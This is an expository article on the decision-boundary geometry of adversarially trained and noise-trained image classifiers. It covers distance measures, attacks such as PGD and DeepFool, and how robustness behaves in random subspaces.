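# Decision-boundary geometry of adversarially trained image classifiers: distance, flattening and spikes

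## Decision boundaries and the two kinds of training

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "frog" or "truck". It thereby divides the space of all possible images into regions, one per class, and the surface between the regions is the decision boundary. A change too small for a person to notice can often move a photograph across the boundary and change its label. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples, and one of the most effective known defenses is to train the network on them. An alternative that takes less computation is to train on images with random noise added. Both kinds of training move the boundary and change its shape, but measurements of these effects do not all agree.

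### Scores, regions and the error set

For an input x, the last layer of a network produces one score per class, called a logit and written f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes how a function called softmax usually turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability, and we can describe the geometry using the logits alone.

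For two classes i and j, let F(x) = f_i(x) − f_j(x). Class i outscores class j where F is positive, and the two tie where F = 0. A point where they tie is on the decision boundary only if no third class scores higher.

A toy classifier with two inputs, a and b, shows that a tie between two classes is on the decision boundary only where no other class scores higher. Class A scores 2a + b, class B scores a + 2b, and class C scores 3 everywhere. The difference between the A and B scores is F = a − b, so A and B tie along the line a = b. At (2, 2) both score 6, more than C, so the point is on the boundary. At (0.5, 0.5) both score 1.5, less than C, so the point is inside C's region. The three regions meet at (1, 1), where all three classes score 3.

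Suppose the correct class for the point (3, 1) is A. The scores are 7, 5 and 3, so the classifier gets it right. The error set for this point is everything the classifier assigns to B or C. Changing the correct class would change the error set without moving the boundary. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use the error set in this way in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, and they assume that an altered image keeps the correct label of the original. That assumption is safe for small changes but fails for large enough ones, which can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of something else.

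Real images have many more inputs. CIFAR-10, the standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the input dimension n is 3,072. The equation F = 0 then describes a surface of 3,071 dimensions, and nobody can write down its shape for a network of practical size. Researchers instead look at two-dimensional slices. They pick two perpendicular directions, u₁ and u₂, and colour each point x + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ by its label. The picture depends heavily on the choice of directions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reproduce slices through a single image in which the boundary is strongly curved, nearly straight, or (for two random directions) a long way off, so a slice gives little evidence about the boundary outside its own plane.

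### Norms and adversarial examples

Papers in this field often measure a change to an image by its ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, illustrate the scale of the ℓ2 norm with pixel values that run from 0 to 1. An ℓ2 norm of 1.0 is then enough to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

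An ℓ2 limit allows every change inside a ball around the image. An ℓ∞ limit of ε allows every change inside a cube whose corners are an ℓ2 distance of ε√n from its centre. For CIFAR-10 and the common limit of 8 levels (ε = 8/255), that distance is 1.74. Distances below are in the ℓ2 norm unless the text says otherwise.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change, measured in ℓ2, that makes a network give an image a chosen wrong label while every pixel stays in its valid range. No practical method solves this exactly, so they approximated it with a general-purpose optimiser. On the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced one small network's accuracy on the training images to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice that size,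 caused the same network no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%.

An attacker can search for the smallest change to an image that flips the classifier's label. Researchers use the size of that change to estimate the image's distance to the decision boundary. An attacker can also set a limit ε on the size of the change and search within it for the change that most increases the classifier's loss. Adversarial training uses this second kind of attack.

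### Adversarial training

Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. Standard training lowers the average loss on unaltered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a worst case inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

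The inner maximisation attacks each image, and the outer minimisation trains the network on the attacked images. If the inner loss is small enough, the cube around the image contains no part of the error set. The formula does not constrain the boundary's shape outside the cubes.

The quickest attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose the loss near x were linear in the pixels. Each pixel may move by up to ε whatever the others do, so the worst change moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient (the list of rates at which the loss rises with each pixel):

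$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which gives the exact worst case for logistic regression and an approximation for a deep network. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best linear step follows the gradient itself. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes this variant, which divides the gradient by its ℓ2 length.

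Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each. With the settings that Mądry and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10, one training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point in its cube, which extends 8 brightness levels either way.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Move every pixel by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss, then pull back any pixel that has strayed more than 8 levels from its original value. Do this seven times.
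3. Keep the original labels, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered images, and move the weights so as to lower it.

In practice attack code also clips pixels to the valid range, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out.

The third step needs justification because the worst image changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem says that if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum, the gradient at that maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds here, since the networks have kinks and seven attack steps find only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment instead, and found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

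They also checked whether PGD misses points with much higher loss. For each of five images per data set, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. The researchers acknowledge that an isolated maximum with a much higher loss could still exist where gradients don't lead PGD. This gap matters for studying the shape of the boundary, because a very thin piece of the error set might be such a place.

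Training with FGSM replaces the seven steps with one. This works tolerably when ε is small, but when ε is large, the network learns to handle only the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and gains no resistance to PGD. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examines piecewise-linear networks and finds that a line in the FGSM direction crosses significantly more linear pieces than a line in a random direction. This is a reason to distrust a single step, because the linear approximation that FGSM relies on is less accurate in the direction it picks than in a random one.

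In 2017, the wide CIFAR-10 network labelled 95.2% of test images correctly after standard training. After PGD training, it labelled 87.3% correctly when the images were unaltered and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with the same limit of 8 levels. So for more than half of the test images, the cube still contained part of the error set. According to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, adversarial training takes up to fifty times as much computing time as standard training.

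### Noise training

Noise training keeps the outer minimisation and replaces the worst case with an average over random changes:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\big]$$

Here each entry of δ is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Each training step adds fresh noise to every image in the batch, keeps the labels and updates the weights. It doesn't search for δ, so it takes about as much computation as a standard training step.

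Recipes differ in how they set σ. Ford and colleagues drew it at random between 0 and a cap, which was 0.4 in their main comparisons, so their networks trained on both faint and strong noise. Cohen and colleagues trained at a fixed σ because their method, randomized smoothing, labels an image by the class that the network most often returns when Gaussian noise of that σ is added to the image. The method also gives a radius within which the label is guaranteed not to change. *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) proves that, without further assumptions about the data, one can expect no benefit from noise training even for randomized smoothing.

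Noise training also leaves some noisy test images in the error set. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.15, a network trained by Ford and colleagues reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images.

### The length and direction of random noise

Intuition from two or three dimensions misleads badly here, and two facts repair most of it.

First, in high dimension the length of the noise is nearly the same in every draw. Its squared length is the sum of n squared entries that average σ² each, so the sum is about nσ² and the length is about σ√n. For n = 3,072 and σ = 0.1, the length is about 5.5, give or take 0.07. Noisy copies of an image therefore lie in a thin shell around it, and practically none land close to the image, even though each pixel changes only a little.

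The second concerns direction. For any fixed unit vector u, such as the one pointing from the image to the nearest part of the boundary, the component of the noise along u is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however large n is. Noise of length 5.5 therefore typically moves the image by about 0.1 along u, and the rest of the movement is perpendicular to u. Vaswani's *High Dim Prob & Lin Alg for ML* gives the general rule that the inner product of two independent random directions is of order 1/√n. For CIFAR-10 that is 0.018, which corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees. In a plane, by contrast, a random line has only a one-in-nine chance of being within 10 degrees of perpendicular to a fixed line.

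Together these facts explain how a network can withstand heavy noise but fail on a faint adversarial change. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat, perpendicular to u, and 0.5 away. At σ = 0.1, the noise has to reach five standard deviations along u to cross it, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws. FGSM with ε = 8/255 makes a much smaller change, but if all entries of u have the same size, it moves the image 1.74 along u and crosses the boundary. If the signs are instead chosen at random, with the same size of change to each pixel, the total length is still 1.74 but the typical movement along u drops to 0.03.

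Goodfellow and colleagues compared noise training with adversarial training on MNIST, with ε = 0.25. A network with standard training misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. The error rate was 86.2% after training with a random ±ε added to every pixel, 90.4% after training with uniform noise between −ε and ε, and 17.9% after adversarial training. They argued that zero-mean noise has an expected inner product of zero with any fixed direction, so most noisy images are no harder for the network than clean ones. In later experiments by Ford and colleagues, networks trained on stronger Gaussian noise did gain some resistance to adversarial changes, so noise training can provide weak protection against them.

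### Why one surface needs several measurements

Bending the earlier flat boundary, 0.5 from the image, into a sphere of radius 0.5 around the image leaves the nearest distance unchanged. But it raises the error volume, meaning the share of noisy copies that land in the error set, from one in 3.5 million to practically all of them, because the noise has length 5.5 and the sphere's radius is only 0.5. If the boundary instead stays flat but gains one thin needle of error set that stops 0.1 short of the image, the distance falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the volume barely changes. Moving the flat boundary outwards changes both distance and volume without any bending.

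Real networks also show some of this independence. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training and noise training both increased the distance to the boundary and the amount of noise the network could tolerate, but adversarial training increased the distance more, while noise training increased noise tolerance more.

Expectations about the decision boundary conflict most clearly over its curvature. Mądry and colleagues sketched two sets of points that a straight line can separate, though separating the squares around those points takes a much more complicated curve. The sketch suggests that adversarial training should make the boundary more intricate. Yet the curvature measurements that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues review showed flatter boundaries after adversarial training. The two are logically compatible, because a boundary can bend gently near the images and sharply elsewhere,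 and measurements taken near the images would miss the sharp bends.

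## Distance to the nearest boundary point

Distance is the simplest of the measurements, and several of the others start from the boundary point nearest to an image. The nearest distance, d, is the length of the smallest change that takes the image there:

$$d(x) = \min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \text{ lies on the decision boundary}$$

A second distance, d∞, measures the change in ℓ∞. It is the smallest per-pixel limit that allows some change to reach the boundary. Both distances measure how far away the boundary is in only one direction per image.

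Many papers report the distance indirectly, as robust accuracy at ε, which is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and whose distance exceeds ε. The 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported under PGD estimates robust accuracy at 8/255 in ℓ∞. Robust accuracy at many values of ε gives the whole distribution of distances.

### The linear case

Suppose the score difference is linear, F(x) = w·x + b. Changing the input x by δ changes F by w·δ, so x + δ lies on the boundary when w·δ = −F(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, so no change shorter than |F(x)|/‖w‖₂ can reach the boundary. The change δ = −F(x)w/‖w‖₂² has this length and meets the boundary at a right angle.

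Under ℓ∞, each pixel value i can contribute at most |wᵢ|·‖δ‖∞ to the total. The sum is at most ‖w‖₁‖δ‖∞, where ‖w‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the weights. An FGSM step reaches this maximum. The two distances are therefore:

$$d = \frac{|F(x)|}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad d_\infty = \frac{|F(x)|}{\|w\|_1}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 pixel values. If all the weights have the same size c, then ‖w‖₂ = c√n, or about 55.4c, and ‖w‖₁ = 3,072c. The ℓ∞ distance is then about 55.4 times smaller than the ℓ2 distance, so an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 corresponds to an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.009, or 2.3 of the 255 brightness levels. If only one pixel value has a nonzero weight, the two norms are equal and the ℓ∞ distance is also 0.5, or 127.5 levels.

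For a boundary of any shape, the ℓ∞ distance d∞ lies between d/√n and d, where d is the ℓ2 distance and n is the number of input dimensions. A 32×32 colour image that is 8/255 from the boundary in ℓ∞ may therefore be anywhere from 0.03 to 1.74 from it in ℓ2. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit guarantees very little about ℓ2 distance, and only experiments can show how much the training increases that distance.

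With more than two classes, d is the smallest of the distances to the rival classes. In the toy classifier with scores 2a + b for A, a + 2b for B and 3 for C, the point (3, 1) belongs to A. The score gap between A and B is 2 and has weight vector (1, −1), so the distance to B is 2/√2 = 1.41. The score gap between A and C is 4 and has weight vector (2, 1), so the distance to C is 4/√5 = 1.79. Therefore d is 1.41, and the nearest boundary point is (2, 2).

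### DeepFool

The score differences of a neural network aren't linear, and finding d exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, got an estimate by applying the linear formula repeatedly. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the score of every class at the current image, and the gradient of each score with respect to the pixels.
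2. For each rival class k, treat its difference from the original class c as linear, and compute the distance |f_k − f_c| / ‖∇f_k − ∇f_c‖₂.
3. Choose the class with the smallest distance and move the image that far, straight towards its linear boundary.
4. If the label hasn't changed, go back to the first step from the new position.
5. Add up all the moves. Because the sum often ends almost exactly on the boundary, lengthen it by 2% to get across.

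The ℓ∞ version divides by the ℓ1 norm in step 2 and moves every pixel by an equal amount in step 3.

A circular boundary shows why one step isn't enough. Let F(a, b) = a² + b² − 1, so the boundary is a circle of radius 1, and start from the point (2, 0), which is a distance of 1 from the boundary. There F is 3 and its gradient has length 4, so the first step is 0.75. The next two steps are 0.225 and 0.0247, for a total of 0.9997.

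DeepFool can also stop at a boundary point that isn't the nearest one. Let F(a, b) = 1 − b − 2a² and start from (0, 0). The gradient there points along the b-axis, so DeepFool moves to (0, 1), finds F = 0 and stops at a distance of 1. But the boundary is a parabola that curves down on both sides of the starting point, and its nearest points are only 0.66 away. DeepFool misses them because the gradient at (0, 0) doesn't reflect this curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that the algorithm is greedy and might not find the smallest change, though they believed its results were good approximations.

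DeepFool outperformed the methods of its time. On one CIFAR-10 network, its changes averaged 2.3% of the image's norm, compared with 2.4% for the optimiser of Szegedy and colleagues and 12% for FGSM. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, while the optimiser took more than 50.

### Flip points

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, searched for the boundary point itself, which they called a flip point. They minimised the distance from the image under the constraints that the two chosen classes have equal probabilities and that no other class has a higher probability. Because the problem may have several local minima, they ran algorithms from three optimisation packages and one of their own. For fewer than 5% of images, some algorithms found a closer point than others.

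They used the flip points to test a common shortcut, which applies the linear formula once at the image and takes the result as the distance. For images less than 0.01 from the boundary, the shortcut gave about half the true distance. For images further away, it underestimated the distance, in some cases by a factor of 20 or more. The direction of the gradient was much more useful than the length from the formula. Searching along that direction until the label flipped gave a distance that was, on average, 1.06 times the flip-point distance. For 7% of the images, however, the search left the range of valid images before it reached the boundary.

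Attacks with a fixed limit can also give a poor estimate of the distance. For one image, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary minimised the loss for the wrong label within an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The resulting adversarial example was 0.494 away, although the closest flip point was only 0.178 away. The attack continued past the boundary because the loss for the wrong class is lower deeper inside that class. Another image was 2.14 from its closest flip point, so an attack with a limit of 0.5 would fail without showing how far away the boundary was.

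Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used a small network that separated only ships from planes, with 84% test accuracy. Its inputs were 200 wavelet coefficients (numbers that summarise an image's patterns at several scales) instead of pixels. They expected the same behaviour in networks trained on pixels but did not test it in this study.

### Upper and lower bounds

When an attack finds a misclassified image at distance r from a correctly classified one, the line segment between them must cross the boundary, so the distance d to the nearest boundary point is at most r. A better attack can only lower this bound. An attack may fail because the image is far from the boundary or because the attack is weak, and we can't tell which from the failure alone.

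A verification method gives a lower bound r on d by proving that no point within distance r of x has a different label. The simplest such proof uses a limit on how fast the score difference F can change. If F changes by at most L per unit of ℓ2 distance, it can't reach zero within a distance of less than |F(x)|/L. For a linear classifier, the smallest valid L is ‖w‖₂, and the bound equals d. For a deep network, computing the smallest valid L is itself NP-hard, and a larger L gives a looser bound.

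Other verification methods solve the problem exactly, given enough time. According to *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024), they are practical only for networks with up to about 100,000 activations (the internal values a network computes from an image). Faster methods replace the network with a simpler, conservative approximation, so they often fail to certify images that are robust. Randomized smoothing also gives lower bounds, but for the smoothed classifier, not the underlying network. Nearly every published distance for a large network is therefore an upper bound from an attack.

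### How far attacks overestimate distance

*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) showed how loose these upper bounds can be. It studied networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into flat-sided regions, and every score is exactly linear within each region. Standard methods can therefore find the nearest boundary point within one region efficiently. Searching every region would give d exactly, but there are far too many to search.

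The attack samples regions instead. It starts from a training image of another class and searches along the line towards the target image for a point on the boundary. It then picks a random point near the best boundary point so far, solves the problem exactly in the region around that point, and keeps the answer if it is closer to the target image. It repeats this for 400 or 500 regions from each of several starting points.

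Croce and colleagues compared it with DeepFool, with PGD from 10,000 random starts, and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change by balancing its length against a penalty for keeping the correct label. On the first 500 MNIST test images, with an ℓ2 limit of 2.0, the networks had these robust accuracies:

| Training | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | PGD | Region attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
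| Standard | 1.8% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 limit | 79.0% | 70.6% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ limit | 91.8% | 64.4% | 53.6% | 3.2% |

DeepFool's loose bounds overstate the ℓ2 distance to the boundary and rank the two kinds of adversarial training in the wrong order. They put the boundary furthest away after adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit. The region attack shows that nearly all the images are within 2.0 of the boundary after this training, nearly the same result as after standard training. The ℓ2-trained network keeps most of its robustness under every attack.

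On CIFAR-10 the errors were smaller. Croce and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' wide network on 100 images, again with ℓ2 limits. If we interpolate between their results, using the stronger attack at each limit, robust accuracy falls to 50% at a distance of about 0.09 after standard training and about 0.54 after adversarial training. DeepFool's figures give about 0.13 and 0.79. DeepFool therefore overestimated both distances by nearly half, but by either measure the distance was about six times larger after adversarial training. This is fairly good evidence that ℓ∞ training increases ℓ2 distance on CIFAR-10, although a better attack could reduce one distance more than the other.

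People still used DeepFool because it was fast. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, it processed 500 images in under a minute on one graphics processor, while the region attack took 150 hours.

Later attacks find closer points with a moderate amount of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, each with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. Some were minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that flips the label. The others were fixed-limit attacks like PGD, which the researchers reran with different values of ε to find the smallest one that worked.

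Since nobody knows the true distances, they took the shortest distance that any attack found for each image as the reference. They then scored each attack by the area A under its curve of robust accuracy against ε:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

Here ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ is the limit at which the reference reduces robust accuracy to zero. The area A equals the average distance found, with misclassified images counted as zero and distances capped at ε₀. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 100%.

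In the May 2025 version of the benchmark, the best ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 were DDN, a minimum-norm attack, and APGD, a form of PGD that adapts its step size, both at 92.9%. A variant of APGD that targets several wrong classes in turn had the highest ℓ∞ score, 97.6%. Two DeepFool implementations had ℓ2 scores among the five lowest. The better one changed the label of 98.6% of the images but scored only 40.6%, because the score also depends on the size of the change.

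An attack's score depends on its implementation as well as its algorithm. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, one library's version of APGD scored 95.9% in ℓ2, while the original code scored 36.2%. Cinà and colleagues noted that the two versions used different loss functions. No attack averaged 100%, so even the best attack overestimates some distances, and combining several gives tighter bounds.

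### How the distance changes during training

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) tracked the distance to the decision boundary during training. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they ran DeepFool on 1,000 random training images and 1,000 random test images and averaged the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances. If DeepFool failed on an image, they added Gaussian noise and retried until it succeeded. Their main results cover 40 epochs of training a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing. They also trained a fully connected network on MNIST.

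The boundary was very close to the images before training, jumped away during the first epoch, and then moved back, quickly at first and more slowly later. The distance kept falling in the late epochs, when accuracy had almost stopped improving. Training and test images had about the same average distance, which is surprising if one expects training to leave a wide margin around the training images. Mickisch and colleagues say they saw the same decline on CIFAR-10 but left those results for a later version of the paper.

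For adversarial training, half of each batch was replaced with PGD examples, while the architecture and loss stayed the same. The distance to the boundary jumped during the first epoch as before, but then stayed high, drifting down slightly on Fashion-MNIST and rising on MNIST. The average ℓ2 distance on MNIST ended nearly twice as large as after standard training.

The researchers had no proven explanation for the decline under standard training, but they had evidence against two obvious ones. Overfitting doesn't explain it well, because the distance fell while test error was still falling. Limited network capacity doesn't explain it well either, because the boundary stayed farther away when the same architecture was trained adversarially.

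Misclassified images may partly explain why the average distance of correctly classified images falls during training. They were much closer to the boundary than the correctly classified ones. The loss penalises these errors, so training moves the boundary towards the misclassified images until it passes them. They then count as correct but are still close to the boundary, which lowers the average distance of the correctly classified group. Mickisch and colleagues also saw a general decrease in distance that these newly corrected images did not fully explain.

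All these distances are upper bounds computed with DeepFool, and the MNIST result is the most doubtful. Croce and colleagues found that DeepFool's errors were largest on an MNIST network with ℓ∞ adversarial training. Mickisch and colleagues trained a network with a different architecture, but some or even all of the near doubling in its measured distance could come from DeepFool missing closer boundary points. The decline in distance under standard training is more reliable because DeepFool's errors were smaller on standard networks, though nobody has shown that these errors stay constant from one epoch to the next. Mickisch and colleagues asked for a check with stronger attacks or verification.

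### Training with a separate limit for each image

Ordinary adversarial training uses the same ε for every image, regardless of its distance from the boundary. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) proposed max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which sets ε for each image to that distance. It looks for the shortest change to the image that changes the predicted label, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that point.

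The linear formula shows why this increases the distance. Let F be the correct class's score minus its rival's, and let x + δ be the nearest boundary point, where F = 0. Suppose a small update to the weights raises F there by a small amount ΔF. The point is now inside the correct region, and the boundary has moved outwards by about

$$\Delta d \approx \frac{\Delta F}{\|\nabla_x F(x+\delta)\|_2}$$

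Moving the nearest boundary point away from an image increases the distance only until another part of the boundary becomes the nearest, so training must repeat the search for the nearest point. The attack used for this search also has to find the nearest point, or the update pushes on the wrong part of the boundary. Ding and colleagues showed that ordinary adversarial training, with its fixed ε, maximises either a lower or an upper bound on the distance instead of the distance itself.

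In the comparison by Ngnawé and colleagues, an MMA network labelled 84.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 41.4% at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The most robust network reached 92.2% and 67.7%. The networks differed in size and many other ways besides the choice of ε, so we can't tell from these numbers whether separate limits help. Adversarial training had nonetheless improved greatly since 2017, when robust accuracy was 45.8%, even though the 67.7% was measured with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks that is harder to withstand than a single PGD run. The most robust network still classified about a quarter of the test images correctly but placed them within 8 brightness levels of the boundary.

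### Whether the scores reveal the distance

Running an attack on every image to estimate its distance from the boundary is slow, but each prediction already provides the gap between the two highest scores. Ngnawé and colleagues asked whether images with larger gaps are also further from the boundary. They called a network margin-consistent if this holds for every pair of images.

Even with a linear classifier, a point with a larger gap between its top two scores can be closer to the boundary. In the toy example, the point (3, 1) has a gap of 2 and is 1.41 from the boundary. At (3, 0), the scores for A, B and C are 6, 3 and 3, so the gap is 3, but the boundary with C is only 3/√5 = 1.34 away. This happens because the difference between the scores for A and C changes faster per unit of distance than the difference between those for A and B. The gap ranks points correctly by distance when all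 the score differences change at about the same rate.

A cap on how fast the gap changes with distance doesn't guarantee that images with larger gaps are farther from the boundary. If the gap can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, an image at distance 1 from the boundary could have a gap of 1 while another at distance 2 has a gap of 0.5, and both would satisfy the cap.

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 robust networks on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. They estimated ℓ∞ distances for all 10,000 test images with FAB, a minimum-norm attack, and compared the two orderings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of image pairs that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. To check FAB, they counted the correctly classified images with an estimated distance above 8/255 and compared the result with the robust accuracy from AutoAttack. On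 CIFAR-10 the two differed by 1.3 percentage points on average.

For 17 of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.82, so the gap ordered 84% to 91% of pairs correctly. On CIFAR-100 the correlation was between 0.74 and 0.85. More robust networks did not have systematically higher correlations. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the layers before the final scores in these networks roughly preserve distances, up to a constant factor, at least in the directions that lead to the boundary.

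The two exceptions were the MMA network, at 0.28, and a 2023 network by Xu and colleagues, at 0.43. Both were trained with methods designed to increase the distance to the boundary directly. This may not be a coincidence, but two networks are too few to show that these methods break the link between score and distance.

The difference matters if someone uses the gap as a warning that an image is near the boundary. In the 17 consistent CIFAR-10 networks, a threshold that catches 95% of the images within 8/255 of the boundary also flags 13% to 33% of the robust images. In the two exceptions, it flags about 83% of the robust images, which makes the warning almost useless.

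Those two networks still contain some information about the distance. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network that takes the values in the last layer before the scores and predicts the distance, using 5,000 training images whose distances they had already estimated. Using its predictions raised the correlation with distance from 0.28 to 0.57 for the MMA network and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other.

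## Distance in many directions around an image

The nearest distance d describes the boundary in only one of the thousands of directions in which an image can change. Two networks can have the same d even if the boundary is close in one direction for the first network and in fifty for the second. To tell them apart, researchers pick a direction, or a set of directions, and measure how far an image can move that way before its label changes. They then compare these distances with the ones a flat boundary would give.

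### What a flat boundary predicts

Suppose the boundary is a hyperplane at distance d from the image, and let u be the unit vector that points straight at it. Moving the image a distance r along another unit vector v brings it closer to the hyperplane by r(v·u). It therefore reaches the boundary at

$$r(v) = \frac{d}{|v\cdot u|}$$

The absolute value lets the image move in either direction along v. If v·u = 0, the image moves parallel to the hyperplane and never reaches it.

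For a random v, the size of v·u is typically about 1/√n, so the distance from the image to the hyperplane along v is typically about √n·d. On CIFAR-10, √n is 55.4. Half of all random lines meet the hyperplane at a distance between 0.87 and 3.1 times √n·d. If d is 0.5, √n·d is about 28, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about half its full range. Many random lines therefore leave the set of valid images before they reach the boundary.

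An attacker who can combine several directions can reach the boundary with a smaller change. Let S be the m-dimensional subspace of changes built from m independent directions. The shortest distance to the boundary within S is along the direction closest to u, and it equals d/‖P_S u‖, where P_S u is the projection of u onto S. For a random subspace, the squared length of this projection is about m/n, so the distance is about √(n/m) times d. An attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change only about ten times as long as the shortest one.

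Mutually orthogonal directions obey a stricter rule. Take k of them, and let r₁ to r_k be the distances at which they meet the hyperplane. The component of u along direction i has size d/rᵢ, and the squares of these components can't add up to more than 1. Therefore:

$$\frac{1}{r_1^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{r_k^2} \;\le\; \frac{1}{d^2}$$

The largest of the k distances is therefore at least √k·d. For a flat boundary, that minimum is about 3.2d with ten orthogonal directions and 7.1d with fifty. If one of the directions is u, its term accounts for the whole sum, so the others never meet the boundary.

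If the boundary is close in many orthogonal directions, it isn't a single hyperplane. Either it bends, or the boundaries of several rival classes pass near the image. But with ten classes an image has only nine rivals, and nine flat boundaries have at most nine independent normal directions. Suppose a perfect search repeatedly finds the nearest boundary point in a direction orthogonal to all the earlier ones. If the boundaries were flat, it would find at most nine points.

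### Random subspaces

The √n factor for linear classifiers goes back to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015). *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved the √(n/m) rule for random subspaces and extended it to curved boundaries. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) covered other kinds of random noise.

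The 2016 theorem gives tight bounds for large subspaces and loose bounds for single lines. With two classes and an error parameter of 0.05, the distance in a subspace of 250 or more dimensions lies within about 15% of √(n/m)·d. For a single random line, the guaranteed range runs from 0.3 to 33 times √n·d. The theorem guarantees these ranges with a probability of only 70%, which falls as the number of classes grows.

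The theorem covers a curved boundary only if its curvature is limited. Fawzi and colleagues measured curvature by the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary from either side without crossing it, taken at the point where that radius is smallest. For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the radius must be at least 500 times d. The condition applies to the boundary between each pair of classes, so sharp corners where three classes meet don't violate it.

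Nobody can check that condition directly for a large network, so they tested the prediction instead. For 1,000 random images per network, they drew a random subspace, searched for the shortest change within it that flipped the label, and divided its length by √(n/m) times the shortest distance to the boundary. A flat boundary gives a ratio near 1. In subspaces with 1% of the dimensions, the average ratio was 1.10 for a small CIFAR-10 network, 1.05 for one trained on MNIST, and 1.04 for two ImageNet networks. The ratios were even closer to 1 in larger subspaces.

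They also built a subspace from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with one dimension for every 228 in the image. For a subspace of this size, the rule predicts that the shortest change that alters the label is about 15 times as long as the shortest one in any direction. The combination of words they found changed the label to "pineapple" and was invisible in the picture.

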